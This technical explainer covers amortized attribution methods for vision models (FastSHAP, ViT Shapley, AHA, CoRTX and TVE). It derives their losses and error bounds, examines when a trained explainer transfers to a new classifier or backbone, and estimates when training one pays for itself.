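The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute Shapley values for many images and teach a network to reproduce them. At 100,000 masks per image, Kernel SHAP would need a billion runs of the target model to label 10,000 images. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train without such labels. FastSHAP replaces the coefficients of Kernel SHAP's regression with the outputs of a network and minimizes the same error over all training images together:

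$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(z) - v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i\,\hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $v_{x,y}(z)$ is the masked prediction $v(z)$ for image $x$ and class $y$, and $\mathbf{0}$ is the empty mask. The explainer, with weights $\theta$, gives patch $i$ the score $\hat\phi_i$. The masks come from Kernel SHAP's distribution $\mu$, which excludes the empty and full masks. The loss is small if the scores of the visible patches add up to the rise in the probability of class $y$ over the blank image.

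As in Kernel SHAP, the exact Shapley values minimize this error for any single image. Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network with enough data reaches the minimum for all images at once. In practice, each training step uses only a few dozen masks per image, far too few to solve the regression for that image alone. The method works because training on one picture of a dog also improves the network's scores for other dogs.

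The proof requires the scores to sum to the difference between the full and the blank image. FastSHAP can enforce this by spreading any shortfall equally over the patches:

$$\hat\phi_i \leftarrow \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v_{x,y}(\mathbf{1}) - v_{x,y}(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

In the earlier four-patch image, suppose the explainer outputs 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08 for A, B, C and D. These sum to 0.73 instead of 0.85, so each score rises by 0.03, to 0.43, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.11. If the next mask shows A and B, the target model's probability is 0.80, which is 0.75 above the blank image, but their scores sum to only 0.61. The training step therefore raises the scores of A and B, and the sum constraint lowers those of C and D.

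For predictions on partly hidden images, FastSHAP by default uses a surrogate, a second classifier like the fine-tuned copy that Covert and colleagues use for masking. Its training minimizes

$$\min_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_t(x)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_z)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the surrogate's class probabilities for the visible part of the image, $g_\beta(x_z)$, are from the target model's for the full image, $f_t(x)$. Training involves three networks: the target model, its surrogate and the explainer.

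Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on images with ResNet-50, before anyone had adapted it to vision transformers. They removed image regions in order of importance and averaged the accuracy over all steps. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 0.42 with FastSHAP and 0.52 with Grad-CAM (lower is better). On Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, the scores were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. When they added regions instead, Kernel SHAP with the same surrogate did better than FastSHAP on both datasets.

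### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues adapted the method to vision transformers in 2022 and called the result ViT Shapley. The explainer is a ViT-Base that starts from the surrogate's weights, which gave a lower loss than starting from random weights. It replaces the classification head with one more attention block and three fully connected layers, which output a score for every patch and every class. Covert and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data, using 32 masks per image in each pass.

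The ViT Shapley experiments used the datasets Imagenette, MURA (X-rays labeled normal or abnormal), and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs). For each score, the table compares ViT Shapley with the best of the other methods and with a random ordering of the patches.

| Dataset | Insertion, ViT Shapley | Insertion, best other | Deletion, ViT Shapley | Deletion, best other | Random order, both tests |
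|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.985 | 0.977 (RISE) | 0.691 | 0.779 (relevance propagation) | 0.95 |
| MURA | 0.971 | 0.957 (RISE) | 0.307 | 0.537 (plain gradients) | 0.85 |
| Pets | 0.945 | 0.946 (RISE) | 0.388 | 0.466 (relevance propagation) | 0.85 |

ViT Shapley had a clear lead on deletion and a small one or none on insertion. It was also better at explaining classes other than the correct one, with an insertion score for these of 0.093 on Imagenette, against 0.023 for RISE. The comparison predates ViT-CX, TIS and LeGrad, so it doesn't show where ViT Shapley would rank today.

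The deletion scores are much higher than the 0.12 to 0.29 that Schinagl and colleagues found on ImageNet, partly because Covert and colleagues computed them with the surrogate, which had learned to recognize objects from a few patches. Covert and colleagues also used the surrogate to train the explainer, so the main test favors ViT Shapley and measures faithfulness to the surrogate more than to the original classifier. They partly addressed this by repeating a version of the test with a separately trained evaluator, and ViT Shapley again came first. When they retrained the classifier on the masked images, several other methods beat ViT Shapley at deletion. They attribute this to information in the shape and position of the deleted area, and ViT Shapley regained its lead for small deletions when they removed the position embeddings.

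ViT Shapley's estimates agree well, but not fully, with real Shapley values. On 100 Imagenette images, their correlation with converged Kernel SHAP values was almost 0.8 for the correct class and almost 0.7 for the others. The original Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to reach the same accuracy, or about 40,000 when it paired each mask with its complement. Fully converged Kernel SHAP maps had a better (lower) deletion score than ViT Shapley's, 0.589 against 0.691, but each took between 30 minutes and two hours to compute, compared with 0.01 seconds for ViT Shapley.

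### Four sources of dependence

This speed doesn't carry over to a new target model because the explainer's loss function depends on the model it was trained to explain, through $v_{x,y}(z)$. The loss also depends on the training images through the average over $x$, on the classes through $y$, and on the surrogate that computes $v$.

The explainer learns about the target model only from the model's outputs on masked images. After training, it receives only an image and a class, so if a developer replaces the target model, the explainer returns the same scores for the same image and class, apart from the normalization step. That step uses the new model's probabilities to add the same amount to every patch's score. The scores then sum correctly for the new model, but their ranking does not change, so a correct sum is not evidence that a transferred map describes the new model.

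Covert and colleagues proved a bound on the explainer's error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl\|\hat\phi - \phi(v)\bigr\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\bigr)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. As training brings the loss closer to $\mathcal{L}^*$, the error must shrink. The bound holds only for the $v$ used in training, however. For a new model with masked outputs $v'$, the triangle inequality adds a second term:

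$$\|\hat\phi-\phi(v')\|_2 \le \|\hat\phi-\phi(v)\|_2 + \|\phi(v)-\phi(v')\|_2 .$$

More training on the old model does not reduce the second term, which is small only if the two models respond similarly to masking. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two masked predictions, so if the models' masked probabilities never differ by more than 0.02, no patch's Shapley value can differ by more than 0.04. But when 196 patches share a total of 0.85, the average score is only 0.004, so even models that agree this closely could rank most patches differently.

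A learned explainer is also tied to the label set it was trained on. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley have a separate output for each class, so an explainer with ten outputs has none for an eleventh class. If the new task also has ten classes, the program runs without an error, but output 3 may now show the evidence for "truck" under the label "parachute". Schinagl and colleagues trained another explainer, AHA, to improve deletion and insertion scores directly. It outputs one map at a time and selects the class through a learned vector of 1,024 numbers, so a new class needs a new vector, which must be trained.

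An explainer may not transfer to a new classifier even if it covers all of that classifier's classes. All ten Imagenette classes exist in ImageNet, so an ImageNet explainer has an output for each. But a classifier with only those ten classes divides the total probability among 10 classes instead of 1,000, so masking a patch can affect its probabilities differently.

The loss and the error bound are both averages over the training images, so they guarantee nothing for X-rays if the explainer was trained only on photographs, even if the target model can handle both. The number of training images seems to matter less than their type. FastSHAP still did better than most other methods with a quarter of the Imagenette training data, and remained competitive with a tenth. That experiment didn't change the type of image, so it doesn't test a move to a new domain. Schinagl and colleagues note that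 representative training images may be unavailable for proprietary models.

A surrogate imitates one classifier, so a new classifier needs a new surrogate. Training it takes a substantial share of the total training time. Jethani and colleagues report 146 minutes for FastSHAP on Imagenette, and 73 minutes for the version of Kernel SHAP that needs only the surrogate. A deletion test run on the old surrogate would also measure faithfulness to the old classifier, not the new one. A classifier trained on randomly masked images can do without a surrogate, and AHA avoids one by filling hidden regions from a reference image.

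Whether a source of dependence causes trouble depends on the change:

| Change | Training signal | Label set | Training images | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task, new head on a frozen backbone | Outdated | Usually wrong | Usually unsuitable | Outdated |
| New weights, same classes and images | Outdated | Still valid | Still valid | Outdated |
| New architecture, same classes and images | Outdated | Still valid | Still valid | Outdated |
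| New kind of image, same target model | Valid, but not sampled there | Still valid | Unsuitable | Unreliable |

A new head is the smallest change to the target model, yet it can invalidate all four parts of the training. These explainers learn only from final class probabilities, so they cannot make use of the backbone's unchanged feature vectors. Fine-tuning on the same classes invalidates fewer parts, and the maps then degrade according to how much the model's predictions on masked images have changed.

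A new architecture adds practical problems. A vision transformer with 32-pixel patches has a 7 by 7 grid, which doesn't match an explainer that outputs 14 by 14 scores. Attention masking also requires each token to represent the same patch in every layer. Swin merges visible and hidden patches into one token, so the surrogate would need a different way to hide patches.

### When training pays for itself

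Training an explainer saves computation only if the developer needs enough maps. If training takes time $T$, the explainer needs $t_e$ per map and an untrained alternative needs $t_a$, the total costs are equal after

$$n^* = \frac{T}{t_a - t_e}$$

maps. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA for about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, on four graphics processors (GPUs). It then takes 0.016 seconds per map. TIS takes 1.167 seconds, so the break-even point is 16,200 / 1.151, or about 14,000 maps. MDA, which searches for the best order of patches separately for each image, takes 13.645 seconds, and the break-even point falls to about 1,200.

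These figures match the published ones, but they compare hours on four GPUs with seconds on one. A developer with four GPUs could also run TIS on all four. Counting GPU time instead of elapsed time multiplies the break-even points by four, if we ignore that training and timing used different types of GPU.

| Alternative to AHA | Seconds per map | Break-even, elapsed time | Break-even, GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
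| MDA | 13.645 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,000 | 77,000 |
| LeGrad | 0.006 | Never | Never |

LeGrad is faster than AHA even when AHA's training time is excluded, so only better maps could justify using AHA instead. AHA did have the better deletion score, at 0.138 against LeGrad's 0.167. Test-time refinement, which adjusts the explainer to one image with a few gradient steps, improves the maps further but takes more time. With three steps, AHA takes 0.547 seconds per map, and the number of maps needed before its total elapsed time matches that of TIS rises from 14,000 to 26,000.

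Whether the older explainers save time depends just as much on the method they are compared with. On Imagenette, FastSHAP makes up for its training time after about 130 maps compared with Kernel SHAP, and after more than half a million compared with Grad-CAM. ViT Shapley's explainer took about 19 hours to train on Imagenette and 60 hours on MURA, using two GPUs. In 19 hours, Kernel SHAP could produce only 10 to 38 converged maps, though they would be more accurate.

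Each retrained explainer must produce enough maps to make up for its own training time. Suppose a company maintains 50 classifiers and wants 1,000 maps for each. Training 50 explainers at 4.5 hours each takes 225 hours, while TIS would produce all 50,000 maps in about 16 hours on a single GPU. An explainer that served all 50 classifiers would need only one training run, and 50,000 maps would be well past the point where its total elapsed time falls below that of TIS. A system that must show a map within a fraction of a second may still need a learned explainer, even if it never recovers the training time.

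### Cheaper training that remains model-specific

Several methods reduce the computation needed to train an explainer, but the explainer still depends on one model and one dataset. *CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of precomputed Shapley values that an explainer needs. The paper describes FastSHAP as heavily dependent on such labels too, which is misleading, because FastSHAP's computation goes into running the target model on masked images.

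CoRTX first trains an encoder, a network that turns each input into a vector, without any Shapley values. For every input $x_i$ it makes a set of randomly masked copies and runs the target model on all of them. It keeps the copy whose output is closest to that of the original, on the assumption that similar outputs have similar explanations. The encoder then learns to give the original and this copy similar vectors, $h_i$ and $h_i^+$, and to keep $h_i$ away from the vectors $h_j$ of other inputs:

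$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(h_i\cdot h_j/\tau)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Finally, a small network on top of the encoder learns to turn these vectors into attribution scores, using Shapley values for a small number of inputs.

The assumption about similar outputs may not hold, since a classifier can reach the same probability from different patches. Chuang and colleagues support it with a theorem that bounds the difference between two explanations by the difference between the two outputs plus a remainder of $\sqrt{M}\,\gamma$. Here $M$ is the number of features, and $\gamma$ is the length of the input vector times the greatest rate at which the model's output can change. This remainder stays even when the outputs are equal. If blanking a 196-patch image to zeros lowers the probability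 by 0.85, $\gamma$ is at least 0.85 and the remainder is at least 11.9, whereas 196 positive scores that sum to 0.85 form a vector no longer than 0.85. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for images, and the evidence for CoRTX has to come from experiments, which Chuang and colleagues ran on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10.

Fewer labels also don't necessarily mean fewer runs of the target model. On a bankruptcy dataset with 96 features, CoRTX generates 300 masked copies of each input, and the published algorithm generates new ones at every training step. FastSHAP used 32 to 64 masks per input on tabular data. A new target model would change which copies CoRTX selects and the Shapley values used in the final stage, so both stages would have to run again.

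Another way to save computation is to train on noisy labels, the subject of *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024). If a cheap estimate of a Shapley value $\phi$ has a random error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero, the expected squared error of an explainer's output $\hat\phi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi-\varepsilon)^2\bigr] = (\hat\phi-\phi)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

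The noise adds a constant to the expected loss, so the output that minimizes the loss is still the true Shapley value. A developer could therefore run Kernel SHAP with far fewer than 100,000 masks per image and let the network average out the errors across similar images. This works only if the errors are unbiased. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on another attribution method's maps may learn that method's biases. Even unbiased labels describe only the target model that produced them.

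AHA, published in 2026, takes less computation to train because its image encoder, a large pretrained vision transformer, stays frozen. Training adjusts only the class vectors and the decoder, which turns the encoder's features into a map. One pass through ImageNet is enough. During training, AHA estimates the deletion and insertion scores from 16 points on each curve. Using 8 points cuts training from 4.5 hours to about 2 and lowers the break-even point with TIS to about 6,300 maps, while making the maps only slightly worse. Schinagl and colleagues still list retraining for each new target model as a limitation, although they found that an explainer can partly transfer between related transformers.

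## Explaining a shared backbone once and swapping the classifier

FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and AHA need retraining even when only the head changes, because they learn from class probabilities. The Transferable Vision Explainer (TVE) learns from the backbone's feature vectors instead. It predicts what the backbone would output for many partly hidden copies of an image, and the current task's head turns these predictions into an attribution map. *LETA* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) first presented the method, and Wang and colleagues published it under its present name at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Both versions use the same derivation and transfer rule.

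### From mutual information to log probabilities

Wang and colleagues define a patch's importance as the information it provides about the target model's output. To score a patch $z$, they use its neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(z)$, because a patch's content is more recognizable with its surroundings. The neighborhood contains the patch and its neighbors up to two steps away on the grid. If a diagonal move counts as one step, this is a block of 5 by 5 patches, or 13% of the image.

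The starting point is the conditional mutual information $I(\mathcal{N}(z);Y_t \mid B)$. It measures how much the neighborhood reduces the uncertainty about the output $Y_t$ when a set $B$ of other patches is already visible. Calculating it requires the probability distribution of image patches, which is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore turn to conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, which they take from work by Xu and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues. This quantity counts only the information that some model in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can use. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, for example, but a simple classifier can't use any of it. The definition is

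$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B\cup\mathcal{N}(z)), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(B) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[-\log f(B;x,y)\bigr].$$

Here $f(B;x,y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to class $y$ when only the patches in $B$ are visible. The penalty $-\log f$ is zero when the probability is one and grows as the probability falls. $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average penalty that any model in the family can reach, and the information is how much the neighborhood lowers this value.

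An explanation concerns one trained model and one class. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the best model in the family with the target model $f_t$, and the average over classes with the chosen class $y$. The difference between the two entropies then becomes the rise in log probability when the neighborhood appears on the background $B$, and the importance of the patch is the average rise over all backgrounds:

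$$\phi_{y,z} = \mathbb{E}_{B}\bigl[\log f_t(\mathcal{N}(z)\cup B;x,y) - \log f_t(B;x,y)\bigr].$$

These two replacements remove most of what distinguished $\mathcal{V}$-information. The original definition uses the best model for each set of visible patches, so the models would be suited to incomplete images. TVE uses the same classifier in both terms, normally one trained on whole images, and sets the hidden pixels to zero. If the classifier responds oddly to a patch of fur on a gray background, that response becomes part of the score. The result is a masking score of the same general kind as those in RISE and Kernel SHAP, motivated by information theory but with no information-theoretic guarantees.

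The main practical difference from those methods is the logarithm. On a log scale, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90. Changes on nearly empty images, where the class probability is low, therefore have much more influence than they would in a Shapley value of the probability itself.

### Two backgrounds instead of all of them

A 5 by 5 neighborhood leaves 171 other patches, which form about $3\times10^{51}$ possible backgrounds. Wang and colleagues keep only two of them, the background with all the other patches visible and the one with none. Writing $Z$ for the set of all patches and leaving out $x$ and $y$, the average over these two cases is

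$$\tfrac12\bigl[\log f_t(Z) - \log f_t(Z\setminus\mathcal{N}(z))\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\log f_t(\mathcal{N}(z)) - \log f_t(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The terms for the full image, $f_t(Z)$, and the blank image, $f_t(\varnothing)$, are the same for every patch, so dropping them doesn't change the ranking. Dropping the factor ½ doesn't either. This leaves the score that TVE uses:

$$\phi_{y,z} = \log f_t(\mathcal{N}(z);x,y) - \log f_t(Z\setminus\mathcal{N}(z);x,y).$$

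In words, it is the log probability with only the neighborhood shown, minus the log probability with only the neighborhood hidden.

In the earlier four-patch image, let each neighborhood be a single patch. The probability of "dog" was 0.60 with only patch A shown and 0.40 with only A hidden. For patch D, it was 0.10 with only D shown and 0.85 with only D hidden.

| Patch | Log rise on blank background | Log rise on full background | Average of the two | TVE's shortened score |
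|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 | log(0.90/0.40) = 0.81 | 1.65 | log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 |
| D | log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 | log(0.90/0.85) = 0.06 | 0.38 | log(0.10/0.85) = −2.14 |

Both versions rank A above D. But D's shortened score is negative even though adding D raises the probability on both backgrounds. A negative value in a TVE map is therefore not evidence against the class, and a heat map that colors negative patches as counterevidence would mislead readers. The dropped terms also differ between images and between classes, so scores are comparable only within one map.

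Using just two backgrounds can also miss important patches. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least two of three parts, say an ear, an eye and the nose, are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding only the ear changes nothing because the eye and nose remain, and showing only the ear changes nothing because one part isn't enough, so the ear gets the same score as an irrelevant patch of sky. Averaging over all backgrounds would separate them, because the ear matters when exactly one of the other two parts is visible, as in half of the backgrounds. Revealing the ear raises the log-probability of "dog" by ½ log 9, or 1.10, on average, while revealing the sky doesn't change it.

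A real image has far more backgrounds between TVE's two extremes. If all backgrounds count equally, nearly all of them show between 66 and 105 of the 171 other patches, so the full average consists almost entirely of roughly half-visible images, and TVE's two cases are the least typical.

Wang and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 ImageNet images with ViT-Base, Swin-Base and DeiT-Base. They plotted the two-case average against an average over 16 or 32 sampled backgrounds, found a positive linear correlation, and concluded that the approximation doesn't affect the quality of the attribution. This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. They call the sampled average the exact value, but 16 or 32 backgrounds give only a rough estimate. Each plot also pools all 100 images. The two-case average contains the difference between the full and the blank image, so images with a large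 difference will tend to have high values on both axes. The pooled correlation could therefore be positive even if the approximation ranked the patches within each image incorrectly, and deletion, insertion and Fidelity scores depend only on that ranking.

The neighborhoods also blur the map. Away from the border, the neighborhoods of two horizontally adjacent patches share 20 of their 25 patches, so one decisive patch raises the scores of everything around it. A corner patch has a neighborhood of only nine patches. Showing nine patches usually gives the classifier less evidence than showing 25, and hiding nine usually removes less, so both terms lower the scores near the border. Because most photographs have their subject near the center, a map with this bias would still look plausible.

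### The meta-attribution and the transfer rule

The score still contains the whole target model, but that model is a head applied to a backbone, $f_t = H_t\circ G$. TVE masks pixels before they enter the backbone, so the head has no part in the masking. All the calculations up to the feature vectors are therefore the same for every task. Wang and colleagues call these vectors the meta-attribution of patch $z$:

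$$g_z = G(\mathcal{N}(z);x), \qquad h_z = G(Z\setminus\mathcal{N}(z);x).$$

The vector $g_z$ is the backbone's output when only the neighborhood is visible, and $h_z$ is its output when the neighborhood is hidden. Substituting them into the score gives the transfer rule:

$$\phi_{y,z} = \log H_t(g_z;y) - \log H_t(h_z;y).$$

This step involves no approximation. If $g_z$ and $h_z$ are exact and the backbone is frozen, the rule gives the same score as masking the complete target model. The head may be linear or nonlinear, with any number of classes, so the label set no longer restricts the explainer.

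The meta-attribution is defined as two feature vectors per patch, which do not measure the patch's importance until a head has turned both into probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe the meta-attribution as the importance of each patch to each entry of the feature vector.

For ViT-Base, the meta-attribution of one image consists of 196 pairs of vectors with 768 entries each. This is about 301,000 numbers, twice as many as the image itself contains. Computing them directly takes 392 runs of the backbone, which is a lot for one map but far fewer than the 100,000 that Kernel SHAP needs. A developer who stores the vectors can produce a map for any class of any task on the same backbone by applying a small head 392 times. With a linear head for ten classes, this takes about 3 million multiplications, less than a thousandth of the work of one ViT-Base run.

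Transfer between tasks follows from splitting the model into backbone and head, so it doesn't require a learned explainer. Learning one only avoids the 392 runs otherwise needed for each new image.

### One set of vectors, two tasks

An invented example shows how the head changes the explanation. Suppose the backbone outputs only two numbers. A patch that shows a dog's ear has $g = (2, 0)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, and a patch of grass has $g = (1, 2)$ and $h = (2, 0)$.

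The first task is to tell dogs from cats. Its head uses the two numbers directly as the scores before the softmax, called logits, for "dog" and "cat". With only the ear's neighborhood shown, the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0} = 0.88,$$

and with the ear's neighborhood hidden it is 0.50. The ear's score is log 0.88 − log 0.50 = 0.57.

The second task is to classify photographs as outdoor or indoor. Its head uses the sum of the two numbers as the logit for "outdoors" and the constant 2 as the logit for "indoors". Both of the ear's vectors sum to 2, so the probability of "outdoors" is 0.50 whether the neighborhood is shown or hidden, and the score is zero.

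| Patch | $g$ | $h$ | Score for "dog" | Score for "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Grass | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | −1.19 | 0.38 |

The ear ranks first for "dog" and the grass ranks first for "outdoors", although the vectors are the same in both columns.

There is some ambiguity about what exactly TVE subtracts. Wang and colleagues write the formula with logarithms of probabilities, but in the text they describe the score as a "gap of logit values". These are different quantities. A log probability is the class's logit minus a term that depends on the logits of all the classes:

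$$\log H_t(v;y) = \ell_y(v) - \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c(v)}.$$

A difference of logits leaves out the last term and so ignores the competing classes. If a patch had $g = (4, 4)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the logit for "dog" would differ by 3, compared with 1 for the ear. But the probability of "dog" is 0.50 in both cases, so the score in the formula is zero. The two versions can therefore rank patches differently, and anyone who reuses the published code or compares results with it should check which version the code calculates.

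With logit differences, an explainer would need to predict only one vector per patch instead of two, because the difference for a linear head with weight vector $w_y$ equals $w_y\cdot(g_z-h_z)$. That vector would also fit Wang and colleagues' description of the meta-attribution better, since each entry measures how much one feature changes between the two masked images.

### Pretraining the explainer

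TVE trains a network $E$ with weights $\theta$ to predict all the vectors from the unmasked image in a single pass. The loss is the squared error of the predictions $\hat g_z$ and $\hat h_z$, averaged over patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\|\hat g_z - g_z\|_2^2 + \|\hat h_z - h_z\|_2^2\Bigr].$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of images and sample patches from them.
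2. For each sampled patch, create one copy of the image with only the neighborhood visible and another with the neighborhood hidden, and run the frozen backbone on both to get $g_z$ and $h_z$.
3. Run the explainer on the original image to get $\hat g_z$ and $\hat h_z$.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the squared error.

Pretraining the explainer uses no class labels, head or surrogate. To explain a prediction later, the developer runs the explainer once, applies the task's head to the predicted vectors, and subtracts the logarithms. The target model's backbone doesn't run during this calculation, so all the map's information about the backbone comes from the explainer's pretraining.

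The main part of the explainer has the architecture of a masked autoencoder, a network design for reconstructing an image from a few visible patches. A 12-layer vision transformer encodes the image and an 8-layer one decodes it, producing a vector of 768 numbers for each patch. Two stacks of 17 feed-forward layers then convert these vectors into $\hat g$ and $\hat h$, respectively. Each layer combines linear maps, normalization and a simple nonlinear function. The layers also transpose the table of patches and features, so the linear maps can mix information between patches as well as within each patch's vector. The encoder alone has as many layers as ViT-Base, so the explainer is larger than the ViT-Base model it explains.

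Wang and colleagues chose 17 layers because they found that this depth generalized well to downstream tasks, the tasks the backbone is used for after pretraining. They don't report which tasks they used to choose the depth. If they later tested TVE on the same tasks, the results would be slightly biased in its favor, even without any training on those tasks.

Pretraining on ImageNet ran for 200,000 steps with 256 images per step (64 on each of four GPUs), for a total of 51.2 million images, or about 40 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Even with one sampled patch per image, the backbone would have to process 102.4 million masked copies. That many backbone runs would be enough to calculate the exact vectors for about 261,000 images. A developer who needs maps for fewer images would save computation by calculating the vectors directly, unless someone else has already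 trained the explainer or each map has to appear immediately.

Squared error isn't an ideal training signal for ranking patches. Hiding 25 of 196 patches often changes the feature vector only slightly, so the vectors $h_z$ of one image are likely to be similar. Suppose hiding one patch's neighborhood gives (9.8, 5) and hiding another's gives (10, 5). An explainer that predicts (9.9, 5) for both has a squared error of 0.01 on each, which is tiny compared with the vectors' squared length of about 125. But its predictions don't distinguish the two patches at all. An explainer can therefore have a low loss and still rank patches poorly, particularly if the head gives a large weight to the small differences.

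### What the error bound guarantees

Wang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error of the scores. Let $\hat\phi$ be the score computed from the predicted vectors and $\phi$ the score from the exact ones. The theorem assumes that the head's probabilities for both kinds of vector are close to each other in relative terms:

$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; r_g = \frac{H_t(\hat g_z;y)}{H_t(g_z;y)} \;\le\; 1+\varepsilon, \qquad 1-\varepsilon \;\le\; r_h = \frac{H_t(h_z;y)}{H_t(\hat h_z;y)} \;\le\; 1+\varepsilon.$$

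Under this assumption, the expected error over the downstream images, classes and patches satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\phi_{y,z}-\phi_{y,z}| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The proof is short. Subtracting the two scores gives $\hat\phi-\phi = \log r_g + \log r_h$. For any positive number $r$, the inequalities $1-1/r \le \log r \le r-1$ hold. The upper one limits each logarithm to at most $\varepsilon$, and the lower one to at least $1-1/(1-\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Adding the two logarithms gives

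$$-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \le \hat\phi-\phi \le 2\varepsilon,$$

and the left-hand limit is the larger in size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, no score is off by more than 0.22, so two patches whose true scores differ by more than 0.44 keep their order.

The theorem assumes most of what one would want to prove, which is that the predicted vectors produce nearly the right probabilities with the new head and on the new images. It then only converts an error in probabilities into an error in their logarithms. Wang and colleagues argue that $\varepsilon$ falls as the pretraining loss falls, but they don't derive a relation between the two. The loss measures distances between feature vectors on ImageNet images, and the head $H_t$ doesn't appear in it.

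The assumption is also hard to satisfy where probabilities are small, because it limits relative error. When only a neighborhood is visible, the true probability of the class might be 0.01. If the explainer's vector gives 0.02, the ratio is 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1 and the bound is infinite.

For a linear head, a more informative bound is easy to derive. Let $w_c$ be the head's weight vector for class $c$, and let $K$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the feature vector is $w_y$ minus a weighted average of all the $w_c$, so it is never longer than $K$. An error in the feature vector can therefore change the log probability by at most $K$ times its length. Combining this for $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ and averaging over the images of the new task gives

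$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\phi_{y,z}-\phi_{y,z}| \le K\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}_t},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the explainer's loss on those images. Pretraining controls neither factor. $K$ belongs to a head that didn't exist when the explainer was trained, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ can be much higher than the loss on ImageNet.

The same explainer error can have a much larger effect with one head than with another. In the dog-and-cat example, suppose the explainer predicts (1.9, 0) instead of the ear's true $g = (2, 0)$. This error changes the log probability of "cat" by 0.09. With a head whose weights are ten times as large, it changes the log probability by 1.0.

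How much $\mathcal{L}_t$ differs from the ImageNet loss depends on the images. Imagenette's photographs come from ImageNet, so the two losses should be similar. CIFAR-10's pictures are 32 pixels wide and must be enlarged sevenfold to fill a 224-pixel input, so each patch is just over two original pixels wide. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks within the range of the pretraining images, and for X-rays they trained the explainer on the new dataset.

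Developers can measure $\mathcal{L}_t$ directly instead of relying on the assumption. Checking one patch takes two runs of the backbone and no labels, so checking 1,000 patches spread over a few hundred images of the new task takes 2,000 runs. Applying the head to both the predicted and the exact vectors also shows how large the errors in the scores are. A perfect result would confirm that the explainer reproduces TVE's two-case score, but not that two backgrounds are enough or that the neighborhoods are the right size.

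### One explainer for each backbone

TVE trains its explainer without the classifier head, but the training still depends on the backbone. Wang and colleagues pretrained a separate explainer for each of ViT-Base, Swin-Base and DeiT-Base. The same training method works across these architectures, but an explainer trained on one backbone does not transfer to another. A company with 50 classifiers on one frozen backbone would need only one explainer, but it would need 50 if each classifier used a different backbone.

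The method applies easily to other backbones because it treats each one as a function from images to vectors. TVE hides squares of the image instead of tokens, so it can use the same 14 by 14 grid even for Swin, which merges tokens between its layers. Only the length of the predicted vectors changes, from 768 numbers for ViT-Base and DeiT-Base to 1,024 for Swin-Base.

ViT-Base and DeiT-Base use vectors of the same length, so a DeiT-Base head will accept vectors from the ViT-Base explainer without an error, but the entries have different meanings in the two models. Even two models that agree on every image, masked or not, can require different explainers. In the two-number example, suppose a second backbone encodes the same information in the opposite order. Its true vectors for the ear are $g = (0, 2)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, and its head uses the second number as the logit for "dog", so the correct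 score is still 0.57. With the first backbone's explainer, this head would receive $g = (2, 0)$ and give the ear a score of −1.43.

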